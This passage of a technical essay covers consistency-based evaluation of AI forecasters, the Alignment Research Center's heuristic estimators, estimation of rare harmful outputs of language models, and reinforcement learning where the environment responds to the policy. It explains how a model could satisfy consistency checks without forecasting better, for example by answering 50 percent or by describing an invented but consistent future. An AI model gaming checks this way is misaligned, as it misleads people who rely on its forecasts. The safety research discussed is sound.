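They started with questions whose answers they could look up. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 2,621 more from news articles, 1,000 of which they used to compare consistency with accuracy. All the events happened after the tested models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned these base questions into groups, for instance two questions, a third about whether both events happen, and a fourth about whether at least one does. A language model scored pairs of questions for relevance, to avoid unrelated combinations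 such as SpaceX's valuation given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and another pass rejected groups that did not have the intended logical form.

The researchers put each question to the forecaster separately. They tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, most of them on 5,000 groups of questions covering ten logical rules. They also checked whether the less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. The table gives some of the correlations for the arbitrage measure.

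| Rule | What the forecasts should satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\neg P) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $F(P) = F(Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | $F(P \vee Q)$ is at least the larger of $F(P)$ and $F(Q)$, and at most their sum or 1 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \wedge Q)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
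| All ten rules together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy, while consistency on some other rules correlated weakly or not at all. The number of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any that did worse than always answering 50 percent. They also grant that part of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge test and got 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. General ability could therefore explain a good part of the combined figures, though it seems less likely to explain 0.92.

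Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation rule on 58 percent of the pairs from forecasting sites. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what results from giving two exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities that add up to 110 percent. The model's average violation on these pairs was 0.07, larger than that of the forecaster who gives both outcomes 0.6.

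### Consistent and wrong

Calculating $V$ also produces the trader's prices, which are a consistent set of forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used them to build ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's forecasts. Given a question, it generates a related one, gets the underlying model's forecasts for both, calculates the trader's prices and returns the price for the original question. The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the corrected forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65. Applying the correction repeatedly narrows the gap.

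In preliminary runs on GPT-4o-mini with up to four rounds of correction, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for correction. Neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

This is consistent with $V$ being a guaranteed saving in log loss, because the guarantee covers the whole group of questions and ArbitrageForecaster reports a forecast for only one of them. If the statement in the earlier example with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 is true, moving both to 0.5 raises the loss on the statement from 0.511 to 0.693 and lowers the loss on the negation from 0.916 to 0.693. The total falls by 0.041, but the forecast for the statement, which is the one reported, gets worse. The correction is also the same whether the statement is true or false, so it carries no information about whether it is true.

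Useless forecasts can score well on a penalty of this kind. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can satisfy several of the rules by answering 50 percent to everything. This strategy passes seven of the ten, including the rules for negation, paraphrase, "and" and "or". It fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and that rule tracked accuracy best on the questions from forecasting sites. Adding more rules does not solve the problem, because a forecaster could pass every check by inventing one complete and logically possible future and giving probability 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else.

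If a developer trained on the arbitrage measure, the obvious safeguard would be to combine it with ordinary log loss on questions that already have answers:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{settled}}(\theta) + \lambda\, V(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Log loss on the settled questions rules out the constant forecast and any invented future that conflicts with known facts. It can't rule out a future that agrees with them. In the earlier halting example, a model that says "halts" with certainty for every program has zero loss on the 400 that halted within the hour. It is also perfectly consistent, so the combined objective gives it the best possible score, although it is wrong about 550 of the other 600.

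Paleka and colleagues suggest several ways of training for consistency. A developer could minimise the violations directly, or train a model on the corrected forecasts that ArbitrageForecaster derives from it and then repeat the process, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the results of its own search. They warn that a model might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, so they propose drawing the rules at random, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. Both would make it harder for a model to pass by specialising in a few rules, but forecasts that consistently described an invented future would still pass.

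### The presumption of independence

The other family of objectives is based on how mathematicians guess. Roughly one in $\ln N$ of the numbers up to $N$ is prime. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A mathematician can estimate how many there are up to $N$ by treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent and multiplying their probabilities, which gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs. Few number theorists doubt that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

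Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to turn this habit into mathematics. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The presumption is that, without any information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the best guess for the mean of their product is the product of their means. An argument can overturn it. The exact relation is

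$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

and the presumption sets the covariance to zero until someone gives a reason not to. Suppose that a program runs two internal tests on a random input. Let $X$ be 1 if the first test passes and 0 if it fails, and define $Y$ in the same way for the second. If the means are 0.3 and 0.5, the first estimate of how often both pass is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Someone then points out that both tests read the same part of the input, and works out that this gives a covariance of 0.05. The estimate becomes 0.20.

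The same thing happens with primes. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Including all known corrections of this sort raises the estimated number of twin primes by about 30 percent. For the pair $x$ and $x+1$, the presumption of independence gives the same first estimate of $N/\ln^2 N$, but noticing that one of the two numbers must be even reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

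Requiring proof would leave most such quantities without an estimate, because it is very hard to prove that no hidden pattern exists. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*, another account of the Center's approach, gives the digits of pi as an example. They look patternless, but proving it seems out of reach. The Center therefore assumes there is no structure unless there is an argument for it.

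### What a good estimator should satisfy

A heuristic estimator $G$ takes a formal expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$ and always returns a number, $G(Y \mid \Pi)$, whereas a proof checker accepts or rejects a proposed proof of a statement. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimated sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate reaches the correct value, 78.

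The 2022 paper asks that an estimator behave like an average and respond sensibly to arguments:

1. $G(c \mid \Pi) = c$ for any constant $c$.
2. $G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$.
3. If there is a proof that $X \ge 0$, some argument based on it guarantees $G(X \mid \Pi) \ge 0$, whatever else $\Pi$ contains.
4. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
5. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
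6. $G(XY \mid \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi)\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ unless the arguments give some reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related.

The paper states conditions 5 and 6 only informally. A valid argument can make an estimate worse, so the paper doesn't require every argument to improve it. In the square roots example, the first proof moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true value.

Simple candidates fail. For example, taking the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds breaks condition 2. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so the estimates should add to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. For Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates), Neyman found an estimator that satisfies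 conditions 2 and 3. It lists the constraints these conditions impose and solves them by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear inequalities. But its estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument, which condition 5 forbids. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that satisfies all six conditions.

The 2024 paper looked for a further condition that would narrow the search, and took it from probability theory. The law of iterated expectations implies that people with consistent beliefs can't predict which way new evidence will move them, because if they could, they would have moved already. The corresponding condition for an estimator, iterated estimation, is

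$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi') \quad \text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi$$

In the example, an estimator that has seen no proofs should estimate that its own answer after the first proof will be 90. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's earlier estimates of other quantities not help it to predict its error:

$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \mid \Pi_2\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \Pi_1, \Pi_2 \subseteq \Pi$$

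If this quantity were not zero, adding some multiple of the earlier estimate would improve the later one.

Both conditions proved hard to use. A programmer might satisfy iterated estimation just by having $G$ recognise expressions that contain $G$ and return the required answer. The conditions also concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so they give little guidance on what it should return for a simple sum or product. Someone still looking for $G$ can't easily test a condition that refers to $G$'s code.

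Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that an outsider can measure. Choose a distribution $D$ of expressions and a predictor $X$, meaning some easily computed feature of each expression. An estimator $f$ is accurate with respect to $X$ if its errors are uncorrelated with the predictor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0$$

Let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimator $3c_2$ is right on average, and its errors are uncorrelated with its output. But the average of $(Y - 3c_2)\,c_1$ is 2, so $c_1$ predicts the errors and the estimator is not accurate with respect to $c_1$. An estimator is accurate with respect to $X$ exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ cannot lower its average squared error. Least-squares regression can find such an estimator from examples, so this condition comes close to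 being a training objective.

It ran into trouble on two problems. One was estimating the mean of the product of $n$ normally distributed variables with mean zero and known covariances. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, which has about 655 million terms when $n$ is 20. A natural shortcut is to add only some of the terms. Christiano and colleagues proved that combining two such shortcuts linearly, so that neither predicts the remaining error, is as hard as the hardest problems of counting solutions, which computer scientists believe no fast program can solve.

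The other problem was the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, one multiplies together one entry from each row, never using the same column twice, and adds up the products over all possible choices. There are three simple estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Regression merges them accurately, but the merged estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries and its permanent therefore can't be negative. One example is a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate makes intuitive sense and avoids these negative values, but the result isn't accurate by the definition.

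Another objection is that someone has to choose the distribution $D$, and the problem does not determine which one is right. MacFie raised the same difficulty about probabilities for conjectures. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation, and that they had no satisfactory formal condition. They also left open how an estimator should treat cherry-picked arguments, such as a calculation of all the positive terms in a sum but none of the negative ones.

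### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Meanwhile, the Center had started testing estimators on a practical problem. A language model may do something harmful on one input in a billion, which developers will never see in testing but which millions of users, or one determined attacker, might trigger. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used a harmless stand-in for such behaviour, the model choosing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They estimated how often this would happen in three small models, with one, two and four layers, given random text from eight specified distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order.

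The true probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each distribution. The estimators were tested on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each could use only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that budget would nearly always return zero.

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token is more likely, then weights each result to correct for the change. One version adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the model's gradients, so it can detect combinations of tokens that matter only together.

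Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. The most elaborate version records the model's final internal state on random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

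Squared error is useless for ranking methods on such small numbers, because an estimate of zero always looks excellent. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

which depends only on the ratio. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The loss is still a proper scoring rule.

Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it might help when a developer trains a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them. It fails when the search doesn't find those inputs, but an estimator that needs no examples might still work.

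*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in both. For the rarest targets, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation splits the internal state into uncorrelated parts, but these can still be dependent, which tends to make it overestimate the probability of rare events. The paper proposes a different family of proper losses, and a method that breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, nine steps with a conditional probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion.

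### Competing with random sampling

By 2025 the Alignment Research Center had a new criterion, described in *Competing with sampling*. A method should use a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to find one catastrophic output. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, then multiply the three estimates.

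The Center's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that this is always possible given the right explanation. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. For each type of network there should be an estimator $G$, and for each $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$ itself, such that $G$ takes no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and

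$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have with the same number of runs. In an earlier version without the context, the explanation could simply contain the answer and $G$ could output it. The context prevents this because a short explanation cannot contain the answers for every possible context.

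The principle's requirement that the estimator be "mechanistic" remains informal. It means roughly that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose that a rough argument gives an average output of 0, and that $G$ then runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs behave the same way. The Center expects that if the network does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and that $G$ will need it.

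The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a given network's average output over inputs that follow a bell curve.

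Their algorithm carries a summary of the distribution of values from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For one ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives a mean output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, while an average over 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. For whole layers, the summary consists of cumulants, statistics of increasing order: the first are the means, the second are the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order $K$ and drops nearly everything above it, which generalises the presumption of independence. Raising $K$ includes more relationships, as adding the covariance of 0.05 did in the example of the two tests.

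For networks with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach the same error. The proof covers polynomial functions in place of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had roughly a thousandth of sampling's error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The theorem implies that, at any fixed depth, the method would outperform sampling if the network were wide enough. How well it performs as depth grows is an open question.

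The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that it outputs whether a value exceeds 3, then compared their algorithm with sampling limited to 5,695 runs. Sampling does worse than always estimating zero once the probability drops below one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million.

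These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them as a training objective. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a larger random one, and it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest the estimates become less reliable as the weights move away from their random starting point. Training builds structure into the weights, and a relationship that was negligible at the start may come to dominate the output. The Center hopes to give the estimator "advice" about such structure, updated at every training step. It compares the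 result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

### Where the right answers come from

A consistency penalty can be computed without knowing the right answers, so Paleka and colleagues could release a set of 3,000 checks on questions that won't resolve until 2028. The constraints come from logic, and a model's answers are compared with the truth only on any settled questions a developer adds. A model can therefore get a perfect score on the unsettled questions while being wrong about all of them.

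A network's weights and input distribution together determine how often it produces a given output, so a heuristic estimator has a definite number to estimate. Researchers can check the estimate wherever brute force is feasible, as Wu and Hilton did with 4.3 billion runs and Wu and colleagues with 17 billion. A method that is wrong on those cases scores badly, however coherent its estimates are. At a probability of 10^-18 nobody can run the check, so confidence in an estimate has to rest on the argument behind it and on the method's record with more common events. Errors matter more when a network is trained on the estimate, because gradient descent lowers the estimated probability of a catastrophe and lowers the real one only as far as the two agree.

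The definite number also depends on a precise description of the inputs. Random bits and bell curves can be described precisely, but developers know the distribution of what people type into a chatbot only through a large collection of examples. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way of handling such distributions among the things the center's programme still needs. Wu and colleagues point to a partial precedent from 2022, in which Fischer and colleagues summarised each class of training images by its means and covariances and trained small classifiers on the summaries.

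## What reinforcement learning optimises when the environment responds to the policy

The penalties and estimators described so far score beliefs about facts that stay the same whatever the model believes. Reinforcement learning scores choices, and its standard theory similarly assumes that the environment, which may be random and unfamiliar, responds only to the agent's actions and not to the policy that produced them. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption because the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on the agent's policy.

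The environment also responds to the policy in some ordinary deployments. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving does better. Once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers start to cut them off, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but the developer needed to know the effect of a policy of driving carefully.

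### Newcomblike decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues add the policy. Their Newcomblike decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) that reduces the weight of later rewards, and two random functions:

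$$T(s,a,\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(s,a,s',\pi)$$

$T$ gives the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ gives the reward, which must be bounded. Both depend on the policy $\pi$, including the probabilities of actions that the agent did not take this time. Both are also defined for actions that the policy never takes, which avoids EDT's problem of conditioning on an event of probability zero. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theory normally assumes that other players respond rationally.

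Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and two actions. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy one-boxes. The predictor knows $p$ and fills the opaque box with probability $p$, so the expected rewards are

$$q(\text{one-box}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{two-box}) = 5 + 10p$$

and the policy as a whole earns

$$J(p) = p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p$$

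Two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing at every value of $p$. But the average reward rises with $p$, so the best policy always one-boxes and gets an average reward of 10, while always two-boxing gets 5.

The result depends on the predictor forecasting the policy. If it forecast the action with 99 percent accuracy, and the agent had no way to randomise unpredictably, an ordinary Markov decision process would describe the problem. The average reward would then be far higher after one-boxing than after two-boxing, so a standard learner would one-box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can draw pseudo-random numbers that nobody foresees, even though anyone with its source code can work out or estimate the probabilities it draws from.

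### Learners can settle only on ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action in each state. Q-learning, a widely used method, updates the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a single state and $\gamma = 0$, $Q$ is just a weighted average of the rewards that followed each action. The learner then needs a rule for choosing. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small probability $\varepsilon$ of trying something else. A softmax learner chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where the temperature $\beta$ falls over time, so its choices concentrate more and more on the best-looking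 action.

Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the true expected future reward from taking $a$ in state $s$ when the environment is responding to $\pi$. A policy is strongly ratifiable if

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s)$$

so it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following this very policy. The term comes from a position in philosophy called ratificationism. Roughly, it counts a decision as rational only if, supposing the agent has made it, no other act has a higher expected utility than the ones it leads to. In reinforcement learning the policy corresponds to the decision, and the sampled action to the act.

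Their main theorem covers learners that in the limit almost always take the highest-valued action, and whose value estimates become accurate if the policy settles down. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. This is because if the limiting policy kept taking an inferior action, the learner's estimates would eventually rank that action lower, and the learner would shift away from it. Q-learning and several common related algorithms meet the accuracy condition if the environment changes continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and the learning rates are suitable.

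In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is $p = 0$. A learner that converges therefore learns to two-box and earns 5, half the maximum reward.

The loss can be much larger. Bell and colleagues describe a problem with two actions. If the policy takes the first action with probability $p$, that action gives a reward of $1 - 100(p - \tfrac12)^2$ and the other gives $-100(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The best policy has $p = 0.505$ and an expected reward of about 0.5. But the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so the only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets −24.

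A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. The actions it still takes must be as good as each other, but those it has abandoned can be better. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that settled on one-boxing before properly trying the alternative could therefore keep one-boxing, though nothing in the algorithm steers it towards that outcome.

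In some problems, the only ratifiable policy is also the best one. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s, an agent must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, who can predict the agent's policy, will go to one of the cities. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, avoiding Death pays 10 and meeting Death pays nothing. If $d$ is the probability of staying in Damascus, staying pays $10(1-d)$ and leaving pays $10d$. The only ratifiable policy is $d = 1/2$, which earns 5, more than any other policy.

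Other problems have several ratifiable policies of different quality. One example is a coordination game in which an agent plays against an opponent using the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but their expected payoffs are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

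### Learners that never settle

A strongly ratifiable policy exists in every Newcomblike decision process whose transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Continuity seems reasonable for a predictor that has to estimate the agent's probabilities by running it many times. But their proof doesn't guarantee that a learner will find such a policy. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner can't converge in Death in Damascus, because it always strongly favours one city instead of choosing each with equal probability.

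Softmax learners can mix, and Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that they may fail too. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and the expected reward of action $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1}) + 4 \cdot 13^3\, \pi(a_i) \prod_j \left(\pi(a_j) - \tfrac14\right)$$

where the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3. Near that policy the product is about 1/1,728, so raising an action's probability by 0.01 adds about 0.05 to its expected reward through the second term. A small accidental preference for one action makes that action look better, and the learner strengthens the preference. Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero never converges here, provided it keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every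 action. The policy it can't hold on to is also the best one. It earns about 2.03, while any policy that gives some action a probability below 1/4 earns less than 1/3.

Their simulations were more encouraging for some problems. The researchers changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, which makes going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Softmax learners reached this policy reliably when the temperature, which was $n^{-\alpha}$ after $n$ rounds, fell slowly enough. The researchers ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each value of $\alpha$ they tested. Convergence was often slow for such simple problems.

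In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner does, and the learner's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Softmax learners did not appear to converge, and $\varepsilon$-greedy learners kept changing the move they played most often, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges, but they have not proved it.

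The share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may settle even if the policy never does. For one-state problems and learners that become nearly deterministic, Bell and colleagues prove that any actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good when the agent always plays them. Always staying in Damascus and always leaving both give a reward of 0, so an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner can alternate between them indefinitely. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so a learner can't end up with a stable mixture of the two.

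They also prove an instability condition. If the learner keeps playing each of several actions a positive share of the time, then while it is mostly playing any one of them, some other action must look at least as good. Otherwise it would never switch. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, even the shares seem to keep changing.

A learner that fails to converge can do worse or better than one that mixes its actions equally. In Death in Damascus, an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ earns about 0.2 a round, because Death nearly always guesses right, whereas mixing equally would earn 5. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the same learner mostly draws and loses about 0.09 a round on average, compared with 3 for the ratifiable policy, which plays each move a third of the time.

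### The missing term in the policy gradient

Many reinforcement learning systems adjust the policy directly by gradient ascent instead of choosing from a table of values. Bell and colleagues left these methods to future work, but their version of Newcomb's problem is simple enough to work out by hand. The derivation below extends their example and is not one of their results.

For a problem with one state, the average reward is $J = \sum_a \pi(a)\, q_\pi(a)$. The product rule gives

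$$\nabla J = \sum_a q_\pi(a)\,\nabla \pi(a) \;+\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla q_\pi(a)$$

The first sum covers the change in how often the agent takes each action. The second covers the change in what each action pays, which is zero in an ordinary environment. The usual policy-gradient estimator multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, and its average is the first sum alone. In Newcomb's problem, differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

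$$\underbrace{10p - (5 + 10p)}_{\text{usual estimator}} = -5, \qquad \underbrace{p \cdot 10 + (1-p)\cdot 10}_{\text{environment's response}} = 10$$

The true derivative is $-5 + 10 = +5$, which agrees with $J(p) = 5 + 5p$. The usual estimator gives $-5$, which has the wrong sign. Most programs adjust a parameter $\theta$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, instead of $p$ itself. This multiplies both numbers by $p(1-p)$, which doesn't change their signs.

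Training starts at $p = 0.5$, where one-boxing pays 5 on average, two-boxing pays 10, and the policy earns 7.5. As training shifts the policy towards two-boxing, its average reward falls steadily to 5. More samples would only make the estimate of −5 more precise. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards, a standard way to reduce noise, doesn't help either, because it leaves the estimator's average unchanged.

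Researchers in performative reinforcement learning study the same kind of environment, mostly with recommender systems and traffic in mind. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two targets. A performatively optimal policy gets the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment it brings about. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it brings about, with that environment held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is optimal and two-boxing is stable. Stability is close to ratifiability, since any policy strongly ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable.

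Much of the field has aimed at stability, usually through repeated retraining. The developer deploys a policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment, deploys that one, and repeats. In Newcomb's problem, this leads to two-boxing after one round. Convergence proofs for this method assume that the environment changes only slightly when the policy does.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removes that assumption by letting the agent draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn. Mandal's algorithm raises the probability of actions that have done well so far, and the mixture of the policies it passes through approaches local stability even if the environment responds discontinuously. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. This gives a meaningful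 limit to learners that would otherwise cycle among policies.

Local stability compares actions mainly in the states that the deployed policies visit, while global stability also accounts for a rival policy that would visit other states. Mandal constructs an environment in which a mixture can be perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount.

Neither property ensures a good reward. In Newcomb's problem, a mixture's gap is 5 times its average probability of one-boxing, so the gap closes only if the agent learns to two-box.

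### Training methods that include the response

One remedy is to score whole policies. A learner that tries policies, records each one's reward and keeps the best will one-box, because it compares the policies' rewards, 10 and 5, and never compares actions within a policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They also suggest training a network to predict reward from a description of the policy, but leave open how practical that is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead applies a worst-case criterion to Newcomb's problem.

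Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient by comparing nearby policies. Their algorithm shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, measures what each version earns in the environment that it brings about, and divides the difference by the size of the shift. In Newcomb's problem at $p = 0.5$, with shifts of 0.1, the two policies earn 8 and 7, and the estimate is

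$$\frac{J(0.6) - J(0.4)}{0.2} = \frac{8-7}{0.2} = +5$$

This works only if the predictor sees each shifted policy. If it keeps filling the box half the time, as it did for $p = 0.5$, one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10. The policies with $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$ then earn 7 and 8, so the estimate is −5 again.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, write the missing terms out explicitly. For an agent that acts over many steps, they prove that the gradient of the expected return is

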